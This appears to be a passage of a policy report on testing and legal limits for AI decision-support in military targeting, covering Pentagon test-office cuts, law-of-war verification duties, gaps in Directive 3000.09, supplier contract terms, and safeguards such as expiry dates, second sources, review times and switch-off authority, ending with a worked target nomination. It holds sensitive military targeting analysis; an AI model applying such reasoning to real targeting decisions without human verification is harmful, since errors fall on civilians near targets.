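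Several critics have asked for parts of such a test. Kane and Chaudhry want accuracy measured against that of human analysts, and measured again for each new model version. They also want experiments on how closely operators check the system's output at wartime speed. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want trials in realistic scenarios under time pressure. The XVIII Airborne Corps figures published in 2024 at least show that accuracy can be compared with that of human analysts.

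### Who is left to run the tests

Congress created DOT&E in 1983 to judge independently whether weapons work. On 27 May 2025 Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff and drop functions that the law did not require. He expected the change to save $300 million a year and help the Pentagon field systems faster, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026).

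Accounts differ on how many people the office had before the staff cut. Breaking Defense reports 126 civilian posts, 106 of them filled, and Steckler puts the cut at nearly 74 per cent. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), from Congress's audit agency, the GAO, gives the most detailed count.

| | Before the cuts | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorized civilian posts | 89 | 30 | 45 |
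| Of these, in land warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Of these, in cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |

The office has therefore recovered some of its posts, mostly outside land warfare. Its list of programmes to oversee also shrank, from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025. On these figures, the number of programmes per post rose from about three to almost six and has since fallen below four, partly because the list is shorter. Some of the 92 programmes no longer overseen had ended or merged with others, but the office decided that some no longer needed oversight.

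The number of posts is also a crude measure of expertise. Staff told GAO that they had taken on programmes in fields they did not know, and that weapons were now more likely to reach troops with undocumented faults. A halt to a support contract disrupted their access to test data for about two months. CBS News reported that soon after the order, the contractor, the Institute for Defense Analyses, was planning to reduce its workforce.

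GAO examined the oversight of weapons in general, so its findings don't show that Maven went untested. NGA assesses vision models, and units run their own trials, but these bodies also build, buy or use the software, so they are less independent than a separate test office would be. Kane and Chaudhry say the Pentagon also relies heavily on suppliers' own benchmarks. The unit responsible for AI assurance began setting up clearer test procedures in spring 2026, then lost staff. Congress had authorized a testing sandbox, a team to evaluate AI models and a committee to oversee them, and by August the Pentagon had missed its deadlines for all three. Chaudhry works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, but the claim about missed deadlines is easy to check.

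### Learning in use or testing first

The Pentagon's leaders see slow testing as a danger in itself. The Department of War (2026), as the administration now calls the Pentagon, published an AI strategy in January in which Hegseth listed test and evaluation among the "blockers" to remove. It calls for the newest models to reach users within 30 days of public release and lets a board waive test requirements that are not in law. Hegseth argues that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." The strategy relies on constant experiments in the field, with feedback within days, to reveal faults.

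There is a serious case for fielding systems after less testing. No test range reproduces a war, and a model that takes a year to approve may be out of date by the time it is fielded. Shanahan thinks that a model without regular updates during a conflict could be worse than no AI. Testing is also expensive. Steckler cites a RAND estimate that it accounts for 21 per cent of the development costs of fixed-wing aircraft. Ukraine used to spend one to two years approving an uncrewed system and now sometimes needs only two weeks. A Ukrainian soldier told Steckler that his unit didn't worry about faulty equipment because they would "simply stop using" anything that went bad.

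In *The Pentagon's Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma*, Schmidt and Guertin (2025) argue instead that cutting tests can slow adoption, because commands hesitate to rely on a system whose limits nobody has described. Both are former directors of DOT&E, so they are attached to the office, but they also have long experience of demonstrations that made weapons look readier than they were. Steckler reports, for example, that in 2024 the captain of a US warship fighting the Houthis put off installing an AI-based update because of uncertainty about using it in combat. Early fielding has also had failures, such as the Switchblade drones that the US sent to Ukraine after limited testing, which underperformed against Russian jamming.

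Learning in use depends heavily on whether users can see a failure. A pilot whose drone crashes knows at once that something is wrong, and has lost only a cheap machine. A targeting cell that approves the wrong building may see an explosion where it expected one and count the strike as a success. The mistake harms the people in the building, and the cell may learn of it months later or never. Learning in use therefore suits software that plans deliveries or schedules aircraft much better than software that proposes targets, unless the force also pays for someone to check the results.

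The Pentagon's strategy requires measures of "usage and mission impact" and bases future funding mainly on them. This can reward over-trust, because usage rises when people trust a tool too much as well as when it deserves their trust. Measures of mission impact could correct for this, but only if they count wrong targets as well as the number struck.

A force can learn from a real operation without acting on untested advice. For two weeks, a headquarters could choose targets in its usual way while the new model runs on the same data and nobody sees its proposals. Analysts would then investigate a sample of the cases, including some in which the staff and the model agreed, since both may have used the same bad record. Schmidt and Guertin similarly recommend trying prototypes alongside proven systems in a controlled and reversible way. The test would require extra work and a short delay. It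 can't show how a crew would respond to the advice, so the force would still need a trial with planted errors.

Kane and Chaudhry suggest saving time on the security review instead. A new model must pass this review, which checks whether the model endangers the network and can take 12 to 18 months. They would let models start on a provisional approval but keep a separate, mandatory test of accuracy. For a model that its supplier updates every few months, this seems better than dropping either check, but it works only if there are enough testers to check accuracy.

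The Pentagon could assess the risk of early fielding by logging, for each model that reaches users within 30 days, the serious faults that users discover in the first three months. Testers would then judge which of those faults a trial of a few hundred cases would have found. Hegseth's case for early fielding would be much stronger if the trials would have caught few of them. If they would have caught most, early fielding would have exposed people near the targets to faults that could have been found beforehand.

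## Rules on how much reliance is permitted

A commander has the same duties under the law of war whether the software behind a recommendation was tested for a year or for thirty days. States wrote most of that law before such software existed, so it contains no rule on how far an officer may rely on a machine. The Pentagon has a policy on machines and the use of force, but it applies to weapons, not advice.

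### What the law of war requires

The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, contains the fullest statement of the duties. People who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is lawful and take all feasible precautions to spare civilians, such as choosing a smaller bomb or a different hour. The rule of proportionality forbids them to attack if they expect civilian harm that is excessive compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". If it becomes clear that the target is civilian, they must call off the attack. The United States and Israel have not joined the treaty, but the US military accepts similar duties in its own law of war manual.

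Software can help with verification and precautions, for example by finding a second photograph of a target or a time when fewer civilians are nearby. Proportionality is harder to delegate. A program may estimate that a strike will kill four civilians, but it cannot calculate whether that is excessive, because the law gives no formula for weighing civilian deaths against military advantage. Four deaths may be excessive if the target is a parked lorry but not if it is a launcher about to fire on a city. Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, accepts that such tools can help protect civilians but warns that they could reduce this judgement to arithmetic. For example, a force may set a non-combatant casualty cutoff value in advance, which is a number of expected civilian deaths usually used to decide who may approve a strike. An officer in a hurry may treat any estimate below the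 cutoff as acceptable, whatever the target.

Judges ask what a *reasonable commander* would have done with the information available at the time. After the Second World War, an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted the German general Lothar Rendulic of unlawfully devastating northern Norway because he had honestly but mistakenly believed that Soviet troops were close behind him. In 2003 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked whether a reasonably well-informed person, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected excessive civilian casualties.

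An officer who has read that a model fails in snow but accepts its label in a blizzard has probably not made reasonable use of the information. If the force never tested the model in snow, or never passed on the results, the officer may have acted reasonably even if the label led them to bomb the wrong building. This standard is fair to individuals, but it gives a force little reason to find out where its software fails.

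### Does accepting a recommendation count as verification?

Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, dispute the common view that decision-support systems are harmless aids because a person decides. Using reported Israeli practice in Gaza as their case, they argue that software now helps identify, select and nominate targets, which can leave people with little real part in decisions that have legal consequences.

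An officer who accepts 100 nominations after a glance has authorized 100 strikes but has learned nothing about the targets.

The opposing argument starts from the wording of the duty, which requires effort but leaves the method open. Generals already rely on analysts, pilots and radar instead of inspecting buildings in person. Under the US manual, the duties fall on people rather than weapons, so a commander could treat a well-tested model as one more source. If the model finds civilians whom analysts miss, a commander who ignores it may be failing to take a feasible precaution. Dorsey cites a paper whose title sums up the broader case, *The Irresponsibility of Not Using AI in the Military*.

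This argument shows that a model's output can be evidence, but not that an officer verifies the output by agreeing with it. A scout's report is also evidence, and a second officer who only countersigns it hasn't checked it. How much checking is required depends on what is "feasible", which states generally read as what is practically possible in the circumstances. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute and may have been able to do little more than send an electronic query, which went unanswered, but staff planning a strike days ahead have time to order a new photograph.

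The most defensible reading is probably that accepting the output is enough only if tests have shown it to be accurate for that task in those conditions, and there is no time for a better check. Courts may not adopt that reading, and Blanchard and Bruun treat how much reliance the law permits as an open question. The law also sets no percentage for how certain an attacker must be. The treaty requires an attacker to presume that a school is not in military use if there is doubt, but it doesn't define how much doubt is needed. A confidence score of 90 per cent, even from a well-calibrated model, therefore can't settle whether the presumption applies.

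### Directive 3000.09 and the gap for advice

The main US policy is Defense Department Directive 3000.09. Ashton Carter, then deputy defense secretary, issued it in 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, and the current version dates from January 2023. According to the Department of War's summary, the people who command or operate a weapon must be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment", and the weapon must have proved reliable under realistic conditions.

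The directive covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, but Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out that it does not extend to software that analyses intelligence, recommends targets or ranks courses of action. It therefore covers a missile that picks out its own target on arrival but not the program that proposed sending it there.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes widening the definition to include software that directs weapons. But it keeps the test of whether a system acts "without further intervention by a human operator", so Maven would remain outside the definition as long as a user has to click. A rule against over-trust has to cover systems with a person in the loop, because only those systems have a user who can trust the advice too much.

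On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, a deadline that passed on 3 September. An article in Just Security described the update as pending in late July, and it does not seem to have been publicly announced since. Trump's order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), covers all AI that national security agencies adopt. It requires systems to be robust, which it defines as maintaining performance even "outside intended operating conditions". Maven's early models, which lost half or more of their accuracy in snow or jungle, would not have met that requirement. The order also calls for standard test methods and training on the limits of AI, but it contains no rule on what users should do with a system that isn't robust.

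The House Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill would make the Pentagon write guidelines for AI systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions on the use of force, including target development, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The draft also includes a programme for reporting AI incidents.

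*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a more detailed Senate committee version, which would require systems to record the data and logic behind target selection and to give operators a way to intervene. Separate Senate bills go further on particular points. Kirsten Gillibrand's would send uncertain outputs for extra human review, and Elissa Slotkin's would require error rates no higher than those of trained people. Just Security compared the bills and found that they do not specify how much time and information a reviewer needs.

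On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a text negotiated from the two chambers' versions. If the House clause becomes law, the Pentagon will still have to write the guidelines, with wide discretion over their content. The 2026 defence act already has a section on notifying Congress of waivers under the directive (summarized in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*), but systems that the directive doesn't cover need no waiver.

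### The Political Declaration and the UN talks

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it. Unlike the directive, it covers decision-support systems. It asks states to train the people who use or approve military AI, so that they understand its limits and can reduce the risk of automation bias. It also asks states to define each system's uses clearly, test it rigorously within those uses, and be able to deactivate it if it behaves in unintended ways.

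The declaration is not binding, and a state can satisfy its training clause without measuring whether the training worked. After being warned that labels might be wrong, the Australian trainees discounted correct labels as well as wrong ones, so a state could train every crew without teaching them which advice to doubt.

The main UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons and, as Dorsey notes, have dealt only with lethal autonomous weapons since they began in 2013. Proposals have included measures against automation bias among operators. But the group holding the talks uses a working definition that describes a system that engages a target "without intervention by a human user". A treaty limited to such systems would not apply to a cell that approves Maven's nominations, even if the treaty set requirements for operators. The Cove, an Australian Army website,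 mentions a joint statement from September 2025 in which 42 states told the group they were ready to negotiate on the basis of its draft text. The group works by consensus, and its mandate ran until the convention's review conference in November 2026.

Blanchard and Bruun set out three options for decision-support systems: add them to the talks on autonomous weapons, start a separate process, or take no specific approach. Adding them would use an existing forum but could slow a negotiation that has already lasted more than a decade. A separate process could deal with reliance directly, if enough states wanted one.

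National standards leave the same question open. According to The Cove, Britain requires "appropriate human oversight" and NATO requires "appropriate levels of judgment and care". As with the US directive, what these standards permit depends almost entirely on what counts as appropriate.

### What suppliers can forbid

A supplier could limit reliance through its contract, but the Pentagon has moved against such terms. Liang reports that in January 2026 Hegseth told the department to make suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused, partly because, as its chief executive Dario Amodei argued in February, current frontier models were not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons. His argument did not cover models that only advise people. Claude was already part of Maven, and the disputed terms would not have stopped an officer from trusting one of its summaries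 too much.

*Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (Freedberg, 2026) links Trump's June order to the Anthropic dispute. Under the order, agencies must ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially modify a system without the government's knowledge and approval. This could make the system's advice more reliable, because testers would learn of an update before crews received it. But a company that discovered a dangerous fault might also need permission to withdraw its model.

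*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the advocacy group ARI, proposes that Congress require suppliers to provide a standard document before any contract, listing a model's training data, known failure modes and appropriate uses. The same model can be safe with one crew and dangerous with another, so ARI draws too sharp a line when it calls brittleness and opacity design problems rather than operator problems. The document would still help, because crews cannot respect limits that nobody has written down.

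### Limits a force could set for itself

The most direct limit is to use each component only in conditions where it has passed tests. The platform could enforce much of this by comparing an image's sensor, season, region and viewing angle with the test record, and hiding the label if they don't match. This check would have caught the failure of the Air Force program when its view changed from slanted to overhead, but it would miss a new kind of netting because no field in the test record describes it.

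A *second source* can catch many kinds of error, provided it doesn't share them. In the earlier example, a model in familiar conditions produced 90 correct alerts and 495 false ones, so 15 per cent were real. Suppose a second source confirms 80 per cent of the real launchers and wrongly confirms 5 per cent of the false alarms. Then 74 per cent of the alerts it confirms are real. If the second source is instead another model that examines the same image and repeats half of the false alarms, the figure is only 23 per cent. After the shift to snow, only 39 per cent of the alerts confirmed by the independent source are real, so a commander in winter may need a third source.

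*Expiry dates* deal with records that were once right but may have become outdated. If a share *r* of listed buildings changes use each year, the chance that an entry is still right after *t* years is (1 − *r*)ᵗ. With *r* at 2 per cent, about 13 per cent of entries are wrong after seven years. To keep the chance of an outdated entry below 1 per cent, staff would have to recheck each entry every six months. In a city full of displaced families, 2 per cent of buildings might change use each day, and staff would then have to recheck each entry every 12 hours.

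With an expiry date, the Minab entry would have expired years before the strike. But staff had reviewed that building several times without correcting its entry, so an expiry date works only if renewal requires new evidence. Otherwise a reviewer can reset the date by confirming that the entry matches the database. Central Command adopted stricter rules for refreshing planned targets after Minab, and their effect will also depend on whether a refresh requires new evidence.

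A *minimum review time* effectively caps the number of targets. If each target needs 30 person-minutes, the hypothetical cell of 20 people on a 12-hour shift can approve at most 480 a day. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want operators to review each AI-generated target carefully at every stage of the targeting cycle. If review takes 30 person-minutes at each of three stages before the strike, the maximum falls to 160 a day. Anyone who accepts Shereshevsky's argument about restraint would consider that reduction a benefit.

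Extra review time helps little, though, if the reviewer spends it on the record that misled the software, and a timer can't show whether an officer is studying a file or has left it open. A better rule would list what the reviewer must open, such as the newest image and the no-strike list, and let the review take as long as those checks require. Units under attack would need an exception.

Many forces already require stricter approval where civilians may be present, usually from a more senior officer. The rule fails if nobody knows civilians are there. At Minab the record listed the site as military, so a rule that applied only to known schools would not have helped. A safer default is to treat every building as occupied by civilians until recent evidence shows otherwise. Seniority alone adds little, because a general who reads the same file will be misled by the same error. The approving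 officer also needs a specialist whose job is to look for signs of civilian use.

*Logs of overrides* help a force find out later whether its reviewers caught any errors. Like the approval rates in the experiments, the override rate means little without knowing how many proposals were wrong, so analysts have to match the log with later findings about what the targets were, including those in proposals the crew accepted. Commanders shouldn't set a quota for overrides, since crews can meet it by rejecting sound advice.

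Finally, someone needs the *authority to switch off* a single component, so that a headquarters can drop a vision model that fails in snow and keep using the map. The headquarters also needs a fallback. If 20 people have replaced 2,000, they can't do the same work by hand, and their commander will hesitate to switch anything off in the middle of a campaign. The force should decide beforehand what will trigger a shutdown, such as four wrong targets in a daily sample of 50, and practise working more slowly without the component.

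### One nomination, line by line

Suppose that at 9.00 on a January day in a northern war, a platform like Maven identifies a shed beside a sawmill as the hiding place of a missile launcher and nominates it for a strike at 14.00. In the table, *lead* means a reason to look further, and *corroboration* means support for a finding that already rests on another source.

| What the screen shows | Permitted use | Reason |
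|---|---|---|
| "Missile launcher, 88 per cent", from a satellite image of the snow-covered site | Lead | The model has passed tests only in desert |
| A military radio signal within 400 metres, two hours old | Corroboration, once an analyst has opened the intercept | It doesn't depend on the image, but it can't place a launcher in the shed |
| Database entry, "brigade repair depot", last checked five years ago | Lead | The entry has expired |
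| Chatbot summary, "The brigade will fire from the sawmill tonight" | None | It combines the label and the entry, and no report mentions tonight |
| Membership score of the sawmill's owner, 83 out of 100 | None | It is no evidence of what is in the shed |
| "No civilians within 100 metres" | None | The estimate uses a pre-war census |
| Ranked third of 60 targets | None | The rank reflects the target's importance if the label is right |

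Nothing on the officer's screen verifies the target. The label, the signal, the entry and the summary all point to the brigade, but the summary repeats two of the others, the entry is too old, and the label comes from untested conditions. With five hours left, a fresh look is feasible, so the law requires one. The officer sends a drone, and an analyst who hasn't seen the label watches the video.

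If the analyst reports a lorry loaded with timber, the officer rejects the nomination and logs the reason. If this is the third such mistake that morning, the commander can switch off launcher labels for images with snow and have the staff recheck every other target that depends on such a label.

Suppose instead that the analyst sees a launch tube under netting, and smoke from the chimney of a house 60 metres away. The video verifies the launcher, and the radio signal corroborates it. The smoke contradicts the estimate that no civilians are present, so the decision goes to the officer who handles strikes near homes. That officer has to consider using a smaller weapon or waiting until the launcher drives off, and then judge whether the remaining danger to the household is excessive.

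If the crew starts to raise the tube towards friendly troops, waiting is no longer feasible and the military advantage of an immediate strike increases. The officer may then be able to attack lawfully while knowing less about the house than the law would have required at 9.00, but the chatbot's sentence and the owner's score still don't count as evidence.
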